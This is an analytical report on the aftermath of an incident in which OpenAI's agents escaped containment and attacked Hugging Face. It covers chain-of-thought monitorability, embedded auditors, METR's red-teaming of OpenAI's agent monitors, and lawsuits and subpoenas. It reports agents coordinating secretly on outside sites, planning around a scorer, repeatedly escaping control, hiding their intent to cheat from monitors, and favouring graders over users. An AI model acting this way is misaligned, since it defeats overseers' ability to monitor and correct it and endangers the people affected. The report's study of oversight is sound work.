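The letter ends with three recommendations to OpenAI. One is to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, letting them work inside the company with continuing access much like an employee's. METR's investigators came in only after the attack and had to ask OpenAI for records. An embedded auditor could look for records without waiting for an incident, and might have noticed the agents' improvised message boards in May. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's November pilot but judged that it fell short of the promise.

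Korbak and colleagues also want OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company. These requests could conflict, because a ban on all unsupervised contact would be clear but would end the close and frequent exchanges that the researchers think safety depends on. They evidently want written rules that allow such exchanges. The rules might list, for instance, what a technical contact may explain to investigators without asking first. OpenAI has since included a section on discussions with employees in its protocols for embedded assessors.

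The recommendation on monitorability could require OpenAI to give up the most. The researchers write that the industry doesn't yet know how to develop and deploy models safely if it can't monitor them. They argue that OpenAI and its competitors shouldn't pursue developments that further reduce monitorability as long as companies rely on it for safety.

OpenAI accepted all three recommendations in general terms in the research leader's memo, sent to staff on October 7, the day before the researchers published their letter. Taken literally, this agreement would require OpenAI to give up any design that made its models more capable but harder to monitor. NPR's account of the memo and of OpenAI's public statement mentions no design the company has agreed to give up.

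### Why readable reasoning matters

Korbak and Balesni had argued for monitorability in July 2025 in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on which they were lead authors. Its roughly forty authors included Wang, Pachocki and Greenblatt, who helped investigate the hack a year later.

Their argument begins with how most current language models compute. To produce each token, the model passes information through a fixed number of layers, from first to last. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write out intermediate results, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. On a hard enough task, the chain of thought is therefore part of the calculation, and anyone reading it sees some of the working.

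Models also tend to write out their reasoning on tasks they could do without it. This is useful to a monitor but less dependable, because further training could remove the tendency.

A model can do some kinds of harm, such as revealing a password, with hardly any reasoning. It would be much harder for it to plan an attack that lasts for days, adapt when parts of the plan fail, and coordinate with other agents if it couldn't write down its reasoning. Monitoring the chain of thought is therefore most promising for more elaborate misbehaviour, which is also among the most dangerous.

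The Hugging Face hack was elaborate in this way, and the agents reasoned about it openly. But the investigators did not read that reasoning until weeks later. Readable reasoning prevents harm only if a person or program reads it in time and can stop the agent.

Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors recommended using monitoring alongside other safety methods because it is not guaranteed to work. A model may leave out something that influenced its answer, or give a tidy justification for a decision it reached in another way.

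### How a company can lose it

Ordinary training can make a model's reasoning less readable without anyone intending it. When a company rewards a model only for correct results, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is in normal English. The model may drift towards abbreviations and odd uses of words that help it reach the answer but mean little to a reader.

A company that penalises a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning may lose its best way of detecting them. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model stopped writing about cheating but often still cheated, and a monitor that had caught it by reading its reasoning then missed much of the misbehaviour.

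A new model architecture could remove the readable text altogether. The model could feed its internal numbers directly into the next round of calculation instead of writing a token and reading it back. This might be more efficient, since a single word carries far less information than the numbers that produced it. But people can't read those numbers as they read sentences, and researchers can only partly interpret them.

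Balesni's project with other companies was about architecture. A company that alone gave up an efficient design might lose ground to competitors that adopted it, so he sought limits that would apply to all of them. Pachocki has also said he wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures", a statement that Korbak and colleagues quote.

Such an agreement would be difficult to negotiate because it would have to specify which designs it excluded, and companies treat their unreleased designs as trade secrets. This may be partly why Balesni's work brought him into conflict with OpenAI. Companies would also need a way to check each other's compliance, which could be another job for embedded auditors.

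### The reported decline

The letter's most specific evidence that monitorability is declining is a line in Korbak's biography about his search for the root cause of "the drop in CoT [chain-of-thought] monitorability in Astra-class models". The researchers don't say how large the drop was, how OpenAI measured it, or whether Korbak found the cause.

A company can measure monitorability by giving a model tasks in which the testers know something about its behaviour, such as whether it used a forbidden hint. A second model reads the chain of thought and tries to work out what happened. If the second model succeeds less often with a new generation of models than with the previous one, monitorability has dropped on that test. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether the Astra models became slightly harder to monitor or much harder.

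If a poorly chosen reward caused the drop in monitorability, OpenAI might be able to fix it by changing the training, but if the architecture caused it, the company might have to choose between monitorability and the design's advantages. The Information's September article pointed to a technique behind Astra, but Korbak and colleagues refer only to "supposed new, less monitorable architectures", without confirming that such designs exist.

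Pachocki's remarks are better evidence of the general trend. According to the letter, he called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". As chief scientist, he presumably sees OpenAI's unpublished results, and he has little obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its models. But the quoted words don't mention Astra, and the letter doesn't give the date or setting of his remarks.

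METR's investigation provides a little independent evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not confidently paraphrase some passages of an advanced model's reasoning, which confirms that parts of it were already hard for experienced researchers to understand. But transcripts from a single week can't show that the reasoning had become harder to understand over time.

The researchers and OpenAI's leadership therefore seem to agree that monitorability is valuable and under threat. Even though OpenAI agrees with the letter, they may still disagree about how much capability or speed the company should give up to preserve monitorability.

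### How far to trust their account

Korbak and Balesni have an interest in how people judge their dismissals, because anyone who wants to work on AI safety at another company needs a reputation for keeping secrets. Their account, that close contact with outsiders was normal and the rules changed suddenly, is also the one that helps them most.

Korbak and Balesni may also still owe OpenAI confidentiality, which would explain why they give no figures on Astra and no details about the documents Balesni shared. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two aren't allowed to disclose a missing fact or would rather leave it out.

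The letter's first readers were insiders, which gives it one advantage over an ordinary public statement. The researchers addressed it to OpenAI's oversight bodies and wrote that "every person on this email thread" understood that the investigation was unprecedented and that policies were still developing. Those readers were well placed to notice if this was false, but they were probably less able to check what Korbak had said to METR, because few of them would have seen the exchanges.

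Other documents support parts of the account:

| Claim by the researchers | Support elsewhere | Still resting on their word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI encouraged work with outside safety organisations | Pachocki and other OpenAI staff co-wrote the 2025 position paper with people from METR, Redwood Research and rival companies | That the same openness applied to a confidential incident |
| OpenAI developed its policies during METR's investigation | Wijk and colleagues describe repeated changes to the visits and the data, and OpenAI published its principles for assessors only in September | What the internal rules said in July and August |
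| Monitorability is declining | Pachocki's remarks, though the letter is the source for them | The drop in Astra-class models |
| Auditors might get less access than OpenAI had promised | Mowshowitz reaches this conclusion about the November pilot | Any connection with the dismissals |

The researchers' claim that the dismissals frightened their former colleagues has the least support. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had already left when they made it, so they must have relied on what people still at OpenAI told them, and those most willing to talk to them were probably sympathetic. The research leader responded directly in the memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

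## How outside audits fared after the investigation

By the time Korbak and Balesni said that independent audits weren't going well, OpenAI had promised outside evaluators far more access than it had ever given them. In November it offered some of them more access than METR's investigators had in August, but much less than it had promised. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people compare the November offer with what METR had or with what OpenAI promised.

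### The promise and the principles

On September 12, seventeen days after METR published its report, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in independent evaluators with employee-level access, as Mowshowitz recounts. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe the commitment as "ongoing, employee-like access".

The phrase is vague, because hardly anyone at a large company has access to everything. A researcher may be able to read most of the research code but not legal files or anyone's salary. Still, employees have some freedoms that visitors usually lack. They stay on after a project ends, can look into something just because it seems odd, and can ask a colleague about it without getting approval first. They also see the everyday chat where problems tend to come up before anyone writes a report about them.

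The principles OpenAI published ten days later are more precise and more modest. Constantin attributes them to Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. The principles organise assessments around safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test. Each claim must state which risks and circumstances it covers, what it assumes and where it stops holding. Together, the claims make up a safety case.

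This gives an assessor a definite question to answer, but it also lets the company choose most of the questions, because the assessor is checking claims the company thought to make. Ahmad seems aware of the problem, because she also wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and find risks that OpenAI may have missed.

Parts of the document relate directly to July's hack. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases for training as well as for finished models, and to ask whether its training methods encourage deception or reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). METR's investigators couldn't examine training at all in August. OpenAI also wants authorised, realistic tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the area where its own precautions had failed.

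OpenAI offers what it calls grey box access for tests of its safeguards. This falls between black box access, where a tester sees only what an ordinary user sees, and white box access, where a tester can inspect everything. The written offer for this work therefore already gave testers less access than some of OpenAI's own engineers presumably have.

OpenAI also said that it would let independent auditors into investigations of AI incidents, which would make METR's invitation in July less of an exception. Incident records are unusually sensitive. Those from July contained working credentials and another company's material, so a leak by an assessor could cause a second breach. A company therefore has good reason to want confidentiality duties that it can enforce against each member of an assessor's staff. OpenAI described the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers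 in an earlier post on external testing.

### The November placements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Staff from each will become "embedded assessors" and work on a subject agreed with the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
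| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; one public report, on released models only |

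OpenAI's work with METR has continued since the dismissals, and the planned access is greater than in August. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to run saved versions of the model from different stages of training and carry out its own experiments, neither of which it could do with HPIM in August. However, OpenAI wrote only that it "intends" to conduct METR's two assessments, and the agreement on the monitoring test is preliminary.

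The choice of Apollo is also of some interest, because Balesni was a founding member. OpenAI evidently didn't hold his dismissal against it.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

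### How the access differs from an employee's

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms three days before OpenAI's announcement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

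Assessors' access to employees is even more limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If any other OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

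That rule makes it hard for a worried employee to tell an assessor something in confidence. But it is clear, which by Korbak's account the August rules were not. An employee who isn't on the list now knows that a conversation with Apollo has to involve OpenAI.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check makes sense because employees can be mistaken. But employees' most useful observations are often ones nobody wrote down, and OpenAI can keep these out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

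Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that may matter more than the limits on conversation. HPIM was an unreleased research model, so under these terms an assessor could not have told the public about most of the agents in the July attack. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to act on them. METR's August terms were less restrictive about publishing results on internal models.

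OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad defended the access, saying it covers "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". These are reasonable defences of a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman had described something different in September.

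According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilot may well fulfill the Accord commitments, but sees the silence about the pledge as a further sign of retreat. Korbak was harsher, writing on X that the pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise" which OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. He also wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

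The whole pilot fails by that standard, because all four assessors have a specific job. The standard is demanding, though. An assessor with a fixed question can prepare for it, and readers can tell whether the assessor answered it, but somebody has to think of the question beforehand. METR's first assessment is a compromise, because OpenAI chose the training run and METR can choose what to look for in it.

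### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had already given two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a view closer to an employee's. From July 21 to August 11, they tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for signs of misalignment. They had access to internal code and documentation and to the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and on October 22 METR released a public account, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

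This work overlapped with METR's investigation of the hack, in which the investigators had to request records. OpenAI therefore gave METR much deeper access for testing the monitors than for investigating the hack, within the same few weeks. The test began on the day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the hack, so OpenAI and METR had presumably arranged it earlier. A company can probably open a system more easily for a planned test than during an incident, when it is still finding out what happened and another company is the victim.

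Rein and Kaufman found several gaps that could have let agents act unmonitored. OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). The two researchers also did not assess changes OpenAI was already making while they worked. The second monitoring test, if it goes ahead, would be a good time to check the repairs.

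The exercise is good evidence that deep access is practical and useful. In three weeks, two people found new weaknesses in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and knew well. But it shows little about how audits were going in October, because the work had ended a month before Altman's pledge and about seven weeks before the dismissals. The public account came out later, the day before Korbak and Balesni's interview.

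METR also reviewed a risk report that week from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

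METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, and an outsider with access to the rest had to point this out. Readers still can't check the examples to judge whether METR's conclusion was right.

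Judging by these reviews, companies do not appear to have silenced METR. It publicly reported weaknesses at two of the leading AI companies within three days. In November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which NPR credits with raising concern about AI systems that build more powerful successors. The audits were producing results, so any problem lay in the conditions under which auditors worked.

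### Working by invitation

The company decides whether an audit happens. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, describes its members' practice as one in which developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking account of the model, its use and the assessor's qualifications. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to find its own faults, but it doesn't help the public when a company would rather not look. The companies with the most to hide also have the least reason to invite assessors. Unless a public authority can compel access, published audits will tend to cover the more willing companies.

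An assessor that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating its second visit while it writes up the first. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs, provide the workspace and approve the staff.

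Tactful auditors have still reported some unflattering findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a finding that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. OpenAI invited Apollo back despite that finding.

Companies also control much of what assessors can publish, and this was normal before the hack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR compiled its public report from what remained.

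The new agreements are better in one way, because they define the permitted reasons for a redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. Transluce can likewise say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee. METR's August statement about redactions served a similar purpose, and such statements now seem to be becoming a normal condition of this work.

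The protection is limited. If OpenAI removes the evidence but leaves the conclusion, readers who wanted an audit so they wouldn't have to rely on trust must still decide how much to trust the assessor.

Time also limits outside audits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, the monitoring test took three weeks, and Transluce will have six weeks. The periods are getting longer, but an assessment still describes a company at one moment, and the company soon changes. The results of the monitoring test came out in October, ten weeks after it ended, and by then OpenAI had already changed the system.

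*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such efforts. It runs from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. A pilot with fixed dates presumably belongs near the bottom, however deep the access. The "ongoing" access Altman promised would have moved OpenAI some way up the scale. The paper also finds that even the best current assessments lack key features that are standard in more established industries, so OpenAI is not the only company falling short.

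### The companies' case for limits

Companies have serious reasons to limit outside assessors' access. Much of one AI model's advantage over another comes from knowing how to train it, and people can remember some of that knowledge after they leave. An assessor may also work with several competitors, and by the spring METR had seen internal models from four of them. According to OpenAI's outline, its protocols for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are usually waits before someone can take a conflicting role.

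Outside access also creates security risks. Every new account on a company's systems gives an attacker another way in, and a small non-profit may be easier to hack than the company it is assessing. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, presents both the case for outside access and a survey of the threats that come with it. Publishing the findings is risky too. The agents in July had planned around what they read about the scorer, and a detailed public account of gaps in a monitoring system could help a later model in the same way. That is a good reason to let a company fix the gaps before the account is published.

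User data may be the hardest problem, because training records and staff messages can contain people's private conversations or customers' documents. OpenAI can decide to risk its own secrets, but it has duties to those users and customers regardless of what it has promised an auditor.

Assessors also differ from employees in a way that the term "employee-like" doesn't capture. OpenAI can discipline or dismiss an employee who mishandles information, but with an assessor it has to rely on a contract, and winning a lawsuit can't make leaked information secret again.

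These arguments support some of the pilot's restrictions better than others. They justify checking assessors' backgrounds, having them work on OpenAI's premises and devices, and delaying publication while the company fixes a flaw. They also justify keeping assessors out of Slack channels about customers or personnel, but it's harder to see how they justify closing every research channel to people who already read the models' raw reasoning. They hardly justify a ban on publishing any result about an internal-only model, because OpenAI could hide how it built the model and still let an assessor report that the model deceived its users or escaped from a sandbox.

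*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and argues that this is a reason to give auditors deeper access. If the public can't see the evidence, somebody independent and qualified needs to see it on the public's behalf. Deeper access can help the company too, because an assessor with little information may miss a real danger or raise the alarm over one the company has already dealt with.

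### Which of the researchers' complaints hold up

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it hasn't. They also worried more broadly that auditors would get much more limited access and scope, and on that the record is mixed. All the terms published so far fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce said so unprompted, though it has every reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Compared with the summer, METR should gain access to training, while Transluce has accepted a limit on publication that METR didn't face.

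There is little evidence that the dismissals caused the retreat. OpenAI published a narrower offer on September 22, before it dismissed anyone. Korbak's word "overpromise" suggests a simpler explanation, that Altman publicly answered a rival's pledge before his staff had worked out what they could deliver. The dismissals may still have made OpenAI's employees more cautious with outsiders, and the approved lists may do the same, but no assessor has yet reported on working there under the new terms.

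In October, the general complaint that audits weren't going well was fair in that a promise had not been kept, but less fair about what auditors could find, given what METR published that same week. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January. Its list of refused requests will be the first direct evidence of how OpenAI responds when an embedded assessor asks to see something outside the plan.

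## What public authorities can require

Transluce can publish a list of what OpenAI refuses to show it, but it can't make OpenAI hand anything over. State and federal officials can issue orders that a court will enforce, and some had done so before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

Public authorities began by trying to secure the evidence. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, directed OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover HPIM, which OpenAI had encrypted, and Korbak's messages to METR about the hack. It probably doesn't cover Balesni's documents for other companies or the logs for the email Wang opened.

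Alabama announced a subpoena, a legal order to supply evidence, on August 24. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) ordered OpenAI to appear on a set date with listed documents. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) blames the hack on a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

### Senator Blumenthal's letter

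Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut sent Sam Altman seven questions on September 9 and asked for answers by September 24 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). His letter draws on METR's report and two later developments. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR's investigation, and researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks.

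Those researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the German site by June and took steps to cut off access. Blumenthal asked when the company first realised that its agents might be using outside sites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. He also asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised.

He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and why it had given them data for only a limited period. METR's report already describes the limits on its access, but only OpenAI can explain why it set them.

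Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, what part it played in the work with auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. OpenAI had put the committee in charge of overseeing the company's own review of the hack. The answers also matter for the November pilot, because Transluce's complete findings will go to this committee.

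Two of Blumenthal's questions were about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on September 3. He asked why the company had deployed a model it acknowledged was harder to monitor, and how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight. These designs move some of a model's reasoning out of readable text.

Senator Blumenthal's footnote for Astra being "less monitorable" links to a post by Korbak on X. Blumenthal was therefore citing Korbak while questioning his employer, OpenAI, about three weeks before Korbak's dismissal became public. That is a little more evidence that Korbak was prominent, but it doesn't show that OpenAI objected to the post, which Blumenthal cites for something the company had itself disclosed.

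Blumenthal's letter gets one detail wrong. He writes that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, but in METR's account the volunteers gave up their runs to learn how the scorer worked.

An individual senator cannot compel answers, so OpenAI was free to decline or reply privately. Blumenthal also used the letter to argue for his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he says would require independent audits.

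### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. News of the dismissals broke on the day of the announcement. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the subpoena, but Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate the hack and would be obvious witnesses.

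California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, the same day the company announced its embedded assessments. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI was assuring the public at the time that such testing was strictly controlled.

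OpenAI's staff let the test run continue after the June 27 alert, which supports the allegation about warning signs. Bonta also writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, which fits the record less well. According to OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day.

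The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes public nuisance as interference with rights that a community shares. This ground lets the state argue about danger to people who have never used an OpenAI product. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

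OpenAI has already told Bonta's office, as part of the state's investigation, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The terms METR worked under in August kept it from looking for such a pattern.

Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, the state received far less information about the hack through its legal powers than METR did by invitation.

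OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included publishing independent reports. METR's report is therefore part of OpenAI's defence. It also helps the state, whose figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's count. That count depends on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI challenged it in court, the state would need other evidence or an expert who could defend the method.

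Bonta wants restitution, any profits that came from the alleged practices, and court orders to end those practices. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count violations another way, for example by the number of customers misled, but the orders could still matter more than the money.

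California Attorney General Bonta's office had dealt with OpenAI over safety before. When the company restructured in 2025, the office negotiated concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### The Federal Trade Commission and METR

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that on September 30 an FTC official confirmed an investigation covering all three organizations. The investigation began before the hack, so METR's August report can't have prompted it, though the report might explain why the FTC took an interest in METR.

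On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. A person familiar with the investigation said that the agency wanted material on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that demands to "third party AI organizations" would follow (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). No report of a demand to METR has turned up.

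The FTC may send a demand to anyone it believes has relevant information, so METR could receive one without being a suspect. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the agency must go to court to enforce it. A promise of confidentiality to a company is not normally a sufficient reason to refuse.

METR has written private reports on the hack and on four companies' internal models, and it has seen evidence Anthropic withheld from the public. The FTC could compare the private reports with the public versions to find out whether redactions or tact softened what METR told the public. It might also obtain METR's side of the correspondence with Korbak.

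Companies let METR in partly because it can't sue them. If they expect its notes to reach a regulator, their lawyers will want to control what its staff see and write down. The FTC could reduce this harm by asking the companies for their own records first and asking METR only for what it can't get elsewhere. Even a narrow demand would take up a lot of METR's time, because it is a small non-profit.

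### What SB 53 protects

Investigators could also learn about AI companies from employees who report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, gives some of these employees special protection. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models, almost certainly including OpenAI.

As enacted, the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows increased risk of catastrophe.

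The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside assessors or the general public.

The employee making the report must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's rules, such as the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of such a risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Hugging Face hack did far less damage than that, but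 an employee could still reasonably believe that it revealed a catastrophic risk.

A company may not dismiss or otherwise retaliate against a covered employee for making such a report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. In court, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

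An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees generally when they report suspected violations of the law to the government or a manager. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, and the suspected violation doesn't have to involve a catastrophic risk. Remedies can include back pay and reinstatement.

### Applying the law to the three researchers

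Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, because both tested or monitored models for dangerous behaviour. Wang probably does too, since a safety case is an assessment of risk, though that depends on her actual duties.

The harder requirement to meet is that the researchers made a protected report. According to NPR, the three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, but SB 53 doesn't protect outspokenness in general, and it doesn't cover their September posts on X. Their open letter went to people with authority at OpenAI, but only after the dismissals, so it can't have been the reason for them.

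Korbak's contact with METR isn't a protected report either. If OpenAI dismissed him only for that contact, SB 53 would be little help to him, even if his managers had approved every message. He would have a stronger case if he had also warned a manager that the drop in Astra's monitorability created a specific danger. He was investigating the drop, so he may well have given such a warning, but he hasn't publicly described doing so.

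Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and executives, who might be suitable recipients for a report that OpenAI's own activities are dangerous. But proposing a joint commitment on monitorability is different from making such a report, and the public doesn't know exactly what he told them. Wang promptly told an executive that she had opened the wrong email, but she was reporting her own mistake. She would need to point to some earlier warning about OpenAI.

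If any of the three researchers could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The company would have to persuade a court that it would have dismissed the person anyway, and it would need to produce the rules, messages and logs it has kept private rather than refer generally to a "pattern of misconduct".

It is unclear whether any of the three researchers has filed a complaint or claim. A complaint to California's Labor Commissioner needn't become public, and under the older law they have a year from their dismissal to file one. If their contracts require arbitration, the evidence might stay private even if they win.

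The state might also obtain the records through its lawsuit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had a culture of putting growth ahead of safety, so his lawyers could argue that its treatment of safety staff is relevant. OpenAI could answer that a dispute over emails and documents is unrelated to how it tested its models.

### Orders and invitations compared

| | METR's investigation | California's investigation and lawsuit |
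|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, within terms OpenAI had agreed | Power to demand any relevant evidence, but OpenAI has allegedly supplied little |
| Speed | Four weeks from agreement to publication | Nearly seven weeks from the September subpoena to the lawsuit, with any trial still to come |
| Expertise | Specialists in AI behaviour | Lawyers, who can hire specialists |
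| Publication | A detailed report with OpenAI's redactions | A public complaint; a judge can seal confidential evidence |

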